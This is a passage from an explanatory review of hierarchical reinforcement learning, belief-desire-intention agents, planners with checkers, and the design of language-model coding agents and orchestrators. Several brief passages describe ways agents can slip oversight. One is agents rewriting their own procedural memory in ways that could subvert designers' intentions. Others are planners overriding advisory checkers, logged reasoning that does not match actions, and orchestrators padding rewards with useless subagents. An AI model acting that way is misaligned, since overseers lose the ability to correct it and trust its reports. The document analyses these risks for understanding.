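Dayan and Hinton tested this on a maze of 32 by 32 squares. They divided it into quarters, divided those into quarters again, and so on, with a manager for each area. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west, or a search within the current area. The feudal learner was slower than an ordinary one at first, because it wasted moves on impossible orders, but later it found the goal much faster. The same happened after the researchers moved the goal. They had done little to tune the learning settings and advised caution in interpreting the comparison.

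They also acknowledged two drawbacks. The workers have to learn to carry out every order their manager could give, including useless ones. A manager with a coarse view may also lack the information to choose well. If its input shows only that the robot is in the north-east quarter, and not which side of a barrier the robot is on, the task can become impossible.

Feudal networks, a neural-network version from 2017, replace the compass directions with a direction in a space of learned features. The manager sets how those features should change over the next several steps, and the worker earns reward for changing them that way. The worker also receives the task reward, so this version only partly follows the rule of reward hiding.

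### Skills with names and subgoals without them

A person can define an option or subgoal by hand, or training can produce it. The mathematics is much the same either way, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to understand what the levels pass to each other.

*Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 1996, describes early controllers as a set of behaviours with a gate that selects one of them. Pattie Maes and Rodney Brooks fixed the behaviours by hand and let the robot learn the gate. Sridhar Mahadevan and Jonathan Connell instead fixed the gate, wrote a reward for each behaviour, and let the robot learn the behaviours. In both cases, the designers knew what each behaviour was for because they had specified either the behaviour or its reward.

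A more recent example comes from air combat. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight finalist teams entered programs that fought one-on-one in simulated F-16s. The program that finished second, described in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope et al., 2021), had an upper level that repeatedly selected one of several policies, each trained for a particular part of a fight. For example, one policy took shots aggressively and another conservatively. In such a design, a log of the upper level's choices shows which policy was flying the aircraft at any moment, but not why the upper level selected it, because a trained network made the choice.

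Option-critic, which Pierre-Luc Bacon and colleagues introduced in 2017, learns its options instead of relying on a hand-made list, which covers only what its designers thought of. The designers set the number of options, and training adjusts the options' policies and ending probabilities to increase the task reward. The resulting options have numbers instead of names, so someone has to watch option 3 run to find out whether it means "drive to the packing table" or is a mixture of movements that no person would group together.

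Director, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes its subgoals easier to inspect. It learns a world model, a network that compresses what the agent sees into a code and predicts how the code will change. Every eight steps, the manager picks a code as the next subgoal, and the worker earns reward for bringing the agent's own code close to it. The subgoal is a list of numbers, but the world model can decode it into an image of what the worker is supposed to reach.

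If the subgoal image shows the robot at the packing table, holding item B, with a pallet in the background, it still does not indicate which of these details matter. This can also be a problem for the worker. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) criticises methods that set an earlier experience as the subgoal, because the worker then tries to recreate every aspect of it. The paper's alternative is an agent that learns subgoals specifying only some features of the situation. On three tasks, including the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, this agent did better than a similar hierarchical agent with whole-image subgoals, and better than agents with no hierarchy.

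Controllers built on language models can write their subgoals in words. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026), each subgoal is written as a short text and normally takes several tool calls to achieve. It remains current until the model marks a boundary and writes another. The two levels can be separate modules, or one model can write the boundaries, subgoals and actions in a single stream. This is the most readable form of the design, but the text is only a label, so the tool calls can do something else while the current subgoal is "find the invoice".

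### How the levels can fail

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) remark in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* that methods such as option-critic, which train both levels from the task reward, tend to fail in practice and often end with degenerate options. Usually, either the options last a single step or one option takes over the whole task.

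If training can adjust when options end, it tends to shorten them until the upper level is choosing at every step and there is no longer a hierarchy. This happens because a controller can achieve anything with single actions that it can achieve with options, so the reward doesn't favor longer options. It favors ending them early, since Sutton and colleagues proved that dropping an option as soon as another has a higher value never reduces the expected reward, provided the values are correct.

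In the other case, one option's policy becomes good enough to do the whole task, so the upper level selects it at the start and never needs to choose again. The controller may still perform well, but it no longer divides the task.

Designers can add a small penalty for each switch, which makes options last longer, but too high a penalty makes one option more likely to dominate. Designers can also fix the length in advance, as Director does with its eight steps, though some subgoals will then end at awkward moments.

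Options can also draw the wrong distinctions, and *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. Some methods merge options that the controller needs to tell apart, such as "fetch B" and "fetch C", so the upper level can no longer specify what the task requires. Others preserve differences that don't matter, such as two slightly different routes to the same shelf. The upper level still makes fewer decisions, but it has to consider unnecessary detail. The paper's own method shapes options using the value estimates of both levels.

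Another difficulty is that both levels learn at the same time. Early in training, the manager may choose aisle 2 and the robot may end up against a wall because the worker cannot steer yet. The record of that attempt makes aisle 2 look like a bad choice, which is misleading once the worker has learned to steer. Discarding old records would solve the problem, but collecting new experience is expensive, especially with real robots.

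HIRO, which Ofir Nachum and colleagues introduced in 2018, corrects the old records instead. Suppose the manager set a subgoal of 2 metres forward, but the untrained worker moved the robot only 1 metre. The current worker would move it the full 2 metres if given that subgoal. The recorded actions look more like its response to a 1-metre subgoal, so HIRO changes the recorded subgoal to 1 metre. The manager can then correctly learn that a 1-metre subgoal leads to the recorded position and reward.

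To find the replacement, HIRO compares ten candidates: the original subgoal, the movement that actually took place, and eight random variations on that movement. It chooses the one that makes the recorded actions most likely under the present worker,

$$\tilde{g} = \arg\max_{g} \sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \log \pi_{\text{worker}}(a_i \mid s_i, g_i),$$

where $c$ is the number of steps the subgoal lasted and $g_i$ is the part of subgoal $g$ that remains to be covered at step $i$. The result is approximate, since none of the ten candidates may fit the actions well. It also leaves a complication for anyone who reads the training data later, because the stored subgoal may not be the one that the manager set at the time.

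A simpler way to avoid the problem is to train the levels one after the other. The 1996 survey reports that Long-Ji Lin trained the behaviours first and then the gate. The upper level then learns about a stable set of skills, but it cannot improve them.

### Why does hierarchy help?

Researchers have expected a hierarchy to improve results because decisions that last longer make it easier to assign credit, sustained behaviour takes the agent further, and choices such as "fetch B" may be easier to learn about than wheel speeds. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested these explanations separately on simulated walking, navigation and manipulation tasks. They traced most of the benefit to better exploration. They also built simpler exploration methods that performed about as well without the full hierarchy.

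Exploration could matter so much because a robot typically gets farther when it changes direction less often. If it takes 100 steps, each in a new random direction, it typically ends up about $\sqrt{100} = 10$ steps from where it started. If it keeps each random direction for 25 steps, it makes four long moves and typically ends up about $25 \times \sqrt{4} = 50$ steps away. A rule that makes the robot keep its direction is enough to produce this gain without a manager.

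Nachum and colleagues chose tasks in which the agent can see the full state, because the benefit of hierarchy is hardest to explain there. The finding may not hold when an agent has to remember things it can no longer see. It still means that a developer who cares only about the final score should try a simpler exploration method first.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes Wayfarer, an agent that finds its own options while it plays. Wayfarer learns features that change slowly during play, such as roughly which part of the game the character has reached. Each feature gives it two options, one rewarded for increasing the feature and the other for decreasing it. These rewards do not depend on the game's score, so the agent can learn to travel long distances before it has scored a point.

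This method could easily learn features that the agent can't affect, such as a countdown timer, which also changes slowly. Wayfarer therefore also trains the same network to predict, from two screens, which action the agent took after the first. This encourages the features to reflect what the agent can control. The resulting options can carry out long sequences of actions. In *Private Eye*, a single option learned to reach a gun that the player needs, which takes about 600 actions in the correct order.

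Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten games that are hard for learning agents. Its median score was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a reference human score. It beat two agents without options that also learn from a single game at a time, and roughly matched DreamerV3, which learns a world model and plays several copies of the game in parallel. With half the usual training, the full agent's median score was 2.51 times that of a version without options, but its mean score was only 1.21 times as high. These comparisons used only three runs per game. No agent scored above zero in *Pitfall!*.

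The researchers also tried a version that used options only to explore and never learned their values. It was competitive in the games that are hardest to explore, but worse overall. They take this as a sign that options also help to assign credit. The evidence for that is thin, because this version also used a different method of random exploration from the full agent. When they compared two versions with the same exploration method, learning the options' values seemed to help only slightly, so exploration is still the best-supported explanation.

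Wayfarer also has the problem of changing levels. Its options keep developing as it sees more of the game, so an option that once led to a reward may later do something else. Lintunen and Machado deal with this by having the agent learn single actions from the experience that its options generate. In one run of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent strongly preferred options soon after it entered a new room and relied more on single actions as the room became familiar. An observer trying to follow the agent through its high-level choices would therefore have fewer of them to examine in the places where it had become skilled.

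### Controllers inside a sequence model

All the designs so far use a purpose-built lower level. Kobayashi and colleagues, at Google, instead looked for skills in a model trained only to predict the next action. They trained sequence models, the type of network that includes language models, on recordings of expert agents that visited coloured squares in a set order. Some recordings came from a small grid and others from a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. None contained goals or rewards. Even so, a simple classifier could identify the expert's current subgoal from the grid model's internal activations, the numbers passed between its layers.

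The researchers then froze the model and trained a second network, the metacontroller, to steer it. The metacontroller produces a code $z_t$, which determines a change to the activations in the middle of the model. It learns to pick changes that help the model predict the expert's actions. A switch, $\beta_t$, determines how long each code lasts:

$$z_t = \beta_t \tilde{z}_t + (1-\beta_t)\, z_{t-1}.$$

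The switch $\beta_t$ keeps the old code when it is near 0 and replaces it with a new code $\tilde{z}_t$ when it is near 1. It works much like the termination probability in the definition of an option. The metacontroller received no information about where one subgoal ended and the next began, but in the robot recordings its switch turned on almost exactly when the expert changed subgoals.

During this stage, the metacontroller has access to the whole recording, including later events. For the last stage, the researchers replaced the part that uses this information with a policy that uses only the past, and trained it by reward. This policy selects a code, and the frozen model turns it into actions until the switch triggers the selection of another. Kobayashi and colleagues call this *internal reinforcement learning* because the policy's actions are changes to another network's activations.

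The researchers tested internal reinforcement learning on longer tasks than those in the recordings. On the grid, for example, the recorded experts visited six squares, while the new task required twelve in an unfamiliar order. The agent received a reward only if it completed the whole sequence. Sampling single actions from the pretrained model succeeded about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no rewards to learn from. Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate, while none of the alternatives the researchers tried succeeded within a million episodes.

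Freezing the model was essential. Training the model and the metacontroller together usually made the switch turn on just once, at the very beginning, so a single code covered the entire task. Option-critic suffers the same collapse, though it is a quite different kind of system.

Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution because their tasks were small and tightly controlled. The tasks also consisted of clean subgoals, which probably made the skills easier to find. The researchers could establish that a code meant "go to blue" because they had designed the tasks and knew every correct subgoal, but nobody has a list of correct subgoals for a large language model.

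Some work on language models has borrowed parts of this idea. *Dynamic Latent Routing* (Yu, Su and Abdullah, 2026) adds one of 32 learned vectors to a model's activations for every four tokens of text. On four question-answering tests, using small models from two families, this raised accuracy by an average of 6.6 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Each vector has a numbered code, so a person can log each choice and then remove a code to see what changes. In tests on six-digit arithmetic, removing particular codes affected particular steps of the calculation.

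However, this is not a hierarchical reinforcement-learning controller in the sense used here. The codes are trained to make the training text more likely, with no reward for completing a task. Each lasts exactly four tokens, whatever the text is about. *OLLM* (2026) likewise adds learned options to a language model and reports better answers in mathematics, but leaves reinforcement learning over those options to future work.

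## How does a goal-oriented modular agent turn a goal into actions?

A goal-oriented modular agent keeps its goal in a form that both its other parts and the people who run it can read. Researchers worked out much of this design in the 1980s and 1990s, and agents built on language models have inherited many of its ideas and some of its problems.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The best-known early version is the belief-desire-intention agent, which draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) illustrates it with OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. Such a system has to predict when each aircraft will arrive, order the arrivals and tell pilots to change speed or hold, as the wind changes.

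The agent keeps three records:

- *Beliefs* are its information about the world. They can be wrong, because they come from limited sensors and from assumptions that sometimes fail.
- *Desires* are the objectives it has to pursue. Several can apply at once, and it may be impossible to satisfy them all.
- *Intentions* are the course of action it has chosen and is now following.

It then repeats a loop:

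1. Update the beliefs with whatever has just happened.
2. List the options, meaning the courses of action that could serve a desire in the present situation.
3. Commit to one of them, which becomes an intention.
4. Carry out the next step.
5. Check for new events and reconsider the intention if necessary.

The agent needs a stored intention as well as the first two records because planning takes time. If planning takes 30 seconds and something in the warehouse changes every 20, an agent that works out the best action afresh after every change, as decision theory recommends, never moves. An ordinary computer program runs to the end whatever happens, so the robot would head for an aisle that closed a minute ago. With a stored intention, the agent can keep to its plan and reconsider only after a significant change. Rao and Georgeff assume that it can recognise such changes instantly. This is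 a strong assumption, because a false alarm wastes planning time and a missed change leaves the robot following an outdated plan.

They also describe three kinds of commitment, which differ in what can make an agent drop an intention. Suppose the robot is on its way to fetch B:

| Commitment | The robot sees that B's shelf is empty | The customer cancels B |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Rejects the observation and keeps trying | Keeps trying |
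| Single-minded | Drops the plan and looks for another | Keeps trying |
| Open-minded | Drops the plan and looks for another | Stops fetching B |

Open-minded commitment is probably the best choice for a customer's order. It also makes the agent easier to divert than the other two would, because a forged cancellation would work as well as a real one.

### Planning from preconditions and effects

A planner builds a course of action from descriptions of single actions. Each action has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. If $s$ is the set of facts that are true now, action $a$ is possible when $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and it leads to

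$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a),$$

where $\text{del}(a)$ contains the facts that the action makes false and $\text{add}(a)$ those it makes true.

Suppose item C is in a locked cage and the key hangs on a hook. The robot has a basket that can hold everything. Leaving out the driving, its actions are:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take key | Key on hook | Robot has key | Key on hook |
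| Open cage | Robot has key; cage locked | Cage open | Cage locked |
| Take C | Cage open; C in cage | Robot has C | C in cage |
| Take A | A on shelf | Robot has A | A on shelf |
| Take B | B on shelf | Robot has B | B on shelf |
| Pack | Robot has A, B and C | Order packed | Robot has A, B and C |

The planner can work backwards from the goal, "order packed". Only packing achieves it, and packing requires all three items. Taking C requires an open cage, and opening the cage requires the key. One valid plan is therefore to find the key, open the cage, take C, take A, take B and pack. The first three steps must stay in that order, but the robot can take A and B at any point before packing, so 20 of the 120 possible orders of the first five steps are valid. A planner that accepts any valid plan can return any of the 20, while one that minimises driving has to compare them. Larger problems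 need a careful search, because $n$ facts allow up to $2^n$ states.

Researchers usually write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file describes the object types and actions, and another lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal.

A *hierarchical task network* adds methods, written by programmers, for breaking large tasks into smaller ones. The planner starts with a large task, such as "fill the order", and breaks it down until only single actions remain. "Get an item" could have one method for open shelves (take it) and another for cages (find the key, open the cage, take it). These tasks resemble the options of a hierarchical reinforcement-learning controller, but people have named them and specified how to divide each one. The planner can use only the methods it has, which makes its plans easier to anticipate but leaves it unable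 to handle a situation that no method covers.

Suppose the robot has A and C in its basket and finds B's shelf empty. The agent deletes "B on shelf" from its beliefs, so "take B" is no longer possible and the rest of the plan fails. It plans again from the current state, without repeating the steps for A and C. If the stock record lists another B in aisle 7, the new plan is to fetch that one and pack. If there is no other B, no plan reaches the goal and the agent should ask a person. It could easily find a plan for a box with only A and C, but that would be a different goal, and the customer or the shift manager should decide whether to accept it.

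### The same parts around a language model

Language-model agents have close counterparts to the three records. Nowaczyk maps beliefs to the agent's memory, desires to its goals and constraints, and intentions to its active plans and tool calls.

**The goal record** contains what the user asked for and any limits on how to achieve it. Nowaczyk recommends turning requests into unambiguous, measurable objectives. For example, "sort out the order" could become "A, B and C in the box by noon". In simpler systems the record is just the user's message, which can get lost when the harness summarizes a conversation that has grown too long.

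**Memory** has four types in CoALA, a framework from *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) by Theodore Sumers and colleagues. *Working memory* holds what the agent needs for the current decision, such as the goal and the latest observations, and persists from one model call to the next. *Episodic memory* stores past experiences ("aisle 3 was blocked on Tuesday"), and *semantic memory* stores facts ("C is kept in the cage"). *Procedural memory* is the agent's knowledge of how to act, stored partly in the model's weights and partly in the agent's code. Sumers and colleagues consider it much riskier to let an agent write to procedural memory than to episodic or semantic memory, because a change can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions.

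**The planner** is usually a language model that reads the goal and the relevant memories. Alenezi distinguishes implicit planning, where the plan emerges in the model's text, from explicit planning, where a module produces a graph of tasks for an executor to run. CoALA describes a four-stage decision cycle, which *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) summarises as propose, evaluate, select and execute.

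**The tool executor** turns a step into a real operation. Nowaczyk separates a router, which picks the tool and fills in its arguments, from a sandbox, which tests preconditions, simulates the action where possible, and then completes or undoes it. The executor can also give each command a unique identifier so that repeating it has no further effect. Without the identifier, an agent that lost the reply to its first request might repeat the request and book two couriers.

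**The checker** compares a plan or a result with the goal and the rules. It can be a short program, a simulator, another model call or a person.

### Acting step by step, or planning first

Most language-model agents alternate short pieces of reasoning with tool calls, a pattern called ReAct that Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. A warehouse agent of this kind might go to C's cage, find it locked, and only then think of looking for a key. The harness can log each thought beside the action that followed it, but the thought may not be what caused the action.

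An agent that plans before acting writes out all the steps and then carries them out. If its memory showed that the cage was locked, it would fetch the key before going there. A person or a program can check the whole plan before the agent starts. But if the plan relies on an outdated stock list, the agent detects the problem only when a step fails.

ReAct works well when mistakes are easy to undo, as when the robot has to walk back for a key. It is less suitable when an early action can rule out a later one. If the agent fetches A and B, seals the only box and then discovers that it can't reach C, it can't undo the mistake by reasoning further. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, think that enthusiasm for agents comes largely from confusing acting with planning. A model's ability to call a tool doesn't guarantee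 that a series of calls will reach the goal. They add that some successful demonstrations used tasks in which subgoals rarely interfered with one another.

An agent can easily combine the two approaches by planning first, working through the plan with a ReAct loop, and writing a new plan when an observation contradicts the old one. The belief-desire-intention loop works in much the same way.

### Does an outside checker help?

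Kambhampati and colleagues propose that a language model should suggest plans and separate critics should test them. In their LLM-Modulo framework, *hard* critics test whether a plan is correct. The program VAL, for example, checks a plan against the formal description of the actions. *Soft* critics judge matters such as style or the user's preferences, and they can be language models themselves. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The framework outputs a plan only when every hard critic accepts it.

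Suppose the model proposes to take A, B and C and then pack. VAL would reject this plan because the cage is locked when the robot tries to take C. The controller can pass that fault back to the model, which may add the key on its next attempt.

People help write the action descriptions and clarify what the user wants, but they are not involved in the repeated prompting. Prompting by hand would take time, and someone who keeps prompting until the answer looks right may end up supplying the answer themselves.

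Any plan the framework returns is guaranteed to be valid according to the action descriptions, but the framework may fail to find one if the model never generates a valid plan.

In early experiments, GPT-4 alone solved about a third of a set of problems in Blocks World, a standard test about stacking blocks. With feedback from VAL, its success rate rose to 82% within 15 rounds, and it reached 70% on a logistics task. On a version of Blocks World with misleading names, it reached only about 10% because the model rarely suggested a plan worth correcting.

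Having the model check its own work was much less effective. In a graph-colouring test, where connected points must have different colours, GPT-4 was no better at verifying solutions than at producing them. Asking it to criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and finished with a wrong one.

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) added outside verifiers to OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length, and to the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini. The smaller model could go through 50 rounds for $2.48, and its success rate reached 97% in one domain. But on a trip-planning test, the researchers stopped after four rounds because these had already cost $535.

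Newer language models can plan, despite earlier claims that they can't. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave several models 360 newly generated PDDL tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner, which had 30 minutes per task. GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none. The researchers then replaced all meaningful names with random strings, which makes no difference to a conventional planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, but GPT-5 fell to 152.

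The best model no longer needs an outside checker to plan competently, but it still failed on nearly a third of the tasks. A checker remains useful because a person can't tell by looking whether a plan of several hundred steps is valid. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to discard invalid plans and did not return its verdicts to the model, so their study doesn't show how much feedback from a checker would help today.

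Every task in these PDDL tests came with a complete formal description. A conventional planner may be the better tool in such cases, since it can solve some of these tasks in seconds on a single processor. Most real work has no such description, and somebody has to write the checker. Kambhampati and colleagues found that language models could help with this too, by listing the checks a travel plan needed and writing code for several of them.

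### What coding agents actually contain

Software work suits checkers because compilers and tests already exist. SWE-agent, which John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an early single-agent design for this work. One language model receives a report of a fault in a code repository and tries to fix it in a ReAct loop. SWE-agent's main contribution was its "agent-computer interface", a set of tools for viewing, searching and editing files that is easier for a model to use than an ordinary command line. The editing tool contains a small checker, which rejects changes that would break the code's syntax.

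Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven more recent systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Most were July 2026 versions, but for Claude Code they had only a snapshot from March. Nine run a plain tool-calling loop, Aider adds a correction stage after each reply, and OpenClaw is a messaging assistant that hands coding work to other agents. Several of the systems can also start subagents.

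The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, is a relative of SWE-agent with about 100 lines of code and a single tool, the command line. Its developers report results in the same range as those of far larger systems. These results come from different models and dates, so they don't show how much the larger systems' extra code helps. Barbaste and colleagues found that most of that code handles things such as safety, the user interface and extensions.

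Few of these systems have a separate planner. The four from companies that make their own models all offer a planning mode, but in Gemini CLI, for example, this mode uses the same model with read-only access. The user approves the plan before the agent can change anything. Pi, a deliberately minimal agent, has no planner at all.

The checkers vary more. Aider checks each edit for syntax errors, compilation errors and failed tests, and returns any problems to the model up to three times by default. Hermes, from Nous Research, checks only when the model tries to finish. If the model has changed code without producing fresh evidence that the code works, Hermes rejects the final answer and makes the model continue.

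The large companies' agents now differ most in how they handle memory. In Codex, a background agent extracts lessons from recent sessions and merges them into a long-term store. Gemini CLI also extracts reusable skills, but places them in an inbox for the user to review. Hermes writes and revises its own skills, the kind of change to procedural memory that Sumers and colleagues warned about.

Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of 13 open-source coding agents, found that designers combine a few basic loops and that the resulting agents lie on a continuum, with no clear types. Readers can therefore infer little about which modules a system contains from a label such as "ReAct agent" or "planning agent".

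### How the design breaks

A *false belief* can pass through every module. If the memory records the key as on its hook but a cleaner has moved it, the planner will write a faulty plan and VAL will accept it, because VAL tests the plan against the same description. This error will show up when the robot reaches the hook. A false belief is harder to catch if the gripper drops C beside the box and the memory records C as packed. A checker that only compares the memory with the order will miss the mistake, so it needs its own evidence, such as a camera view of the inside of the box.

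Long-term memory makes false beliefs more likely to persist. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticises CoALA for separating facts from experiences without giving them different rules for updating. "C is kept in the cage" should stay in memory until someone moves C and a new fact replaces it. "Aisle 3 was blocked on Tuesday" should fade unless the aisle keeps getting blocked. An agent that treats both alike may forget where C is and avoid aisle 3 for months.

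A *planner can ignore its checker* when the checker's verdict is only advice. By default, Hermes responds to repeated failed calls by adding a warning to the tool's result, but the model can carry on. In the generic agent loop that Alenezi sets out, the agent tests each proposed step against its policies and repairs any that break them, but then executes the repaired step without testing it again. If a repair fails, the loop can still run a forbidden action. LLM-Modulo avoids this problem by sending every revised plan back to the critics.

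*Endless replanning* happens when each new plan fails for the same reason. A missing key can keep an agent searching the same three hooks until noon. Nowaczyk recommends budgets and explicit stopping conditions, and the agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied apply them very unevenly:

| Agent | How it detects repetition | Default limit on length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Stops after 5 identical tool calls or 10 identical pieces of output; a model also checks after 30 turns | 100 turns |
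| Hermes | Warns after 2 identical failures; can stop after 8, but this is off by default | 90 rounds |
| OpenCode | Asks the user after 3 identical tool calls | None |
| Pi | None | None |

Checking for identical calls takes little computation, but it misses repeated searches that the model words slightly differently each time. A limit on the length of a run stops these too, but it may also cut off a long job that was going well.

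One language model may do nearly all the work in a modular agent, which is hard to see from a diagram. It can write the plan, choose the tools, summarise the history that becomes its memory and check whether the job is finished. If it misinterprets the goal, the error can affect every part of the agent. The procedures that should constrain the model are also often hard to find. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) describes them as largely implicit in the model's weights or scattered across prompts, skill libraries and scripts, and proposes storing them in an explicit graph that the agent can consult and update.

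A boundary between modules constrains the model only if ordinary code enforces it. The instructions for OpenCode's editing tool include a warning that edits will fail on files the model hasn't read. Barbaste and colleagues found no code that tracks what the model has read, so the edits go through anyway. In Mistral Vibe's planning mode, the harness lets the model write only to the plan file, so a model that misunderstands its instructions can write a bad plan but can't change the program.

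## Which family do current systems belong to?

Companies use words such as "agent", "swarm" and "hierarchical" loosely, so a product's label is a poor guide to its design. Three tests work better, although some systems give mixed results:

1. How many decision loops are there, each with its own memory?
2. Is what passes between the levels learned, or written in a form people can read?
3. Is the goal a record that someone can read and edit?

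Role names are an unreliable guide to how many loops a system has. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), an orchestrator creates research tasks for a pool of subagents, and the harness changes a subagent's prompt, tools and role with each assignment. A subagent that finishes a browsing task keeps its work history and becomes a reviewer when it is next idle. The "browsing agent" and the "reviewer" can therefore be the same agent at different times, and its review may reflect assumptions from its earlier task.

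The question about what passes between levels has two parts, whether the message is readable and how it was chosen, because training by reward can also produce readable text. An orchestrator may write its instructions in plain English while a trained policy chooses what to delegate. A reader can then understand the instruction without being able to tell why the orchestrator gave it.

A goal counts as an editable record only if the system reads it while running, so that changing the record changes what the system does. A controller trained to play one Atari game fails this test. Its goal was in the reward, which it used only during training, so editing the reward has no effect until someone retrains it.

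The table applies the tests to six systems from 2024 to 2026. Claude Code is a coding agent. Kimi's agent swarm and the "puppeteer" have orchestrators trained with reinforcement learning. Gemini Robotics and Helix control robots, and Agentless repairs software in a fixed series of steps.

| System | Loops with their own memory | What passes between parts | Goal | Closest family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
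| Claude Code | One, plus one per subagent | Text | Editable text | Modular agent; multi-agent system when it delegates |
| Kimi's agent swarm | One, plus one per subagent | Text from an orchestrator trained by reward | Editable text | Multi-agent system with a learned upper level |
| Puppeteer | Arguably one | A learned choice of who acts next, plus text | Text | Modular agent with a learned controller |
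| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | One, or two if the motor model counts | Text | Editable text | Modular agent with a learned executor |
| Helix 02 | One | Learned numbers | Text command at the top level only | Layered learned controller |
| Agentless | None | Text | Fault report, plus fixed code and prompts | None of the three |

### Coding agents that start subagents

Among the coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied, Aider has no subagents by design, while Claude Code's subagents can start subagents of their own. Claude Code delegates by writing an assignment for a subagent, which works in its own context window and returns a result.

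Claude Code can therefore be a modular agent on one run and a multi-agent system on the next, depending on whether the model delegates. An organisation that approved it as a single agent might find several agents working on a large task. Because the goal and the assignments are text in both cases, the change is easy to detect if the harness logs them.

Some systems add a layer above existing harnesses. OpenHands can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as its backend. Omnigent, from the software company Databricks, coordinates eleven vendors' harnesses but has no code-editing loop of its own. Classifying such a system requires examining each harness as well as the layer above.

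It is harder to establish whether a coding agent learned to delegate through reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, uses OpenAI's material on Codex as evidence of how companies deploy parallel agents, but does not claim that OpenAI has published a training objective for those agents. Kimi K2.5 was the only industrial system in the survey whose developers explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning.

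### How Moonshot trains an orchestrator

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes this training. The orchestrator can use tools itself or create subagents and give them subtasks to carry out in parallel. Each subagent has its own working memory and sends back only the relevant results.

Moonshot trains only the orchestrator and keeps the subagents' weights fixed. The subagents run on saved versions of the model from partway through training. To save computation, Moonshot starts with small subagents and later replaces them with larger ones. The training algorithm treats the subagents' results as observations, much like the output of a search engine.

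Training the orchestrator while keeping the subagents fixed avoids two problems. The first is credit assignment, because the final answer can be right despite a subagent's mistake, or wrong even though some subagents did their work correctly. The second is instability, which tends to occur when everything is trained together, as when both levels of a hierarchical reinforcement-learning controller learn at once. Keeping the subagents fixed probably also helps keep the messages readable, because the orchestrator can earn reward only with instructions that an unchanged language model can follow.

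The reward has three terms:

$$r_{\text{PARL}} = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

PARL stands for parallel-agent reinforcement learning. The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards it for the share of subtasks they complete, and $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures the quality of the final result. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ fall to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the final result is rewarded.

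Suppose both weights start at 0.2 and each term runs from 0 to 1. Early in training, an orchestrator that creates many subagents, all of which finish, earns 0.4 even if the final answer is wrong, while the same run earns nothing late in training.

The two temporary terms address faults that Moonshot reports. In *serial collapse*, the orchestrator falls back on working as a single agent and never explores delegation. A bonus for creating subagents counters this, but it encourages *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the task usefully. Moonshot added the completion term to discourage that.

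Moonshot also limits the length of a run by counting *critical steps*, which measure how long the work takes when subagents run at the same time:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(m_t + \max_i w_{t,i}\right).$$

Here $m_t$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $w_{t,i}$ is the number that subagent $i$ takes. Of the subagents in each stage, only the one that takes the most steps adds to $C$. Suppose the task is to find the prices of 12 couriers, and each price takes five steps to find. One agent working alone needs 60 steps. If the orchestrator takes one step to create four subagents and gives each of them three couriers, $C$ is $1 + 15 = 16$. If it gives nine couriers to one subagent and one to each of the others, $C$ is $1 + 45 = 46$.

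This rewards an even division of the work but doesn't penalise waste. Ten more subagents running pointless five-step searches would leave the count at 16. Subagents can also easily satisfy the completion term by finishing trivial subtasks. Once the temporary terms are gone, the published reward doesn't directly penalise the orchestrator for useless subagents that finish before the slowest useful one.

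The training tasks also encourage delegation. Many require searching a large number of independent sources or following several long lines of reasoning, which a single agent would struggle to finish within the step limit. The prompts never explicitly instruct the orchestrator to work in parallel. Moonshot reports that accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training. This suggests that the orchestrator avoided serial collapse, but it doesn't show how much each part of the reward contributed. According to the survey of orchestration training, outsiders cannot reproduce the full details of Moonshot's data, optimiser and ablations (tests that remove one component at a time).

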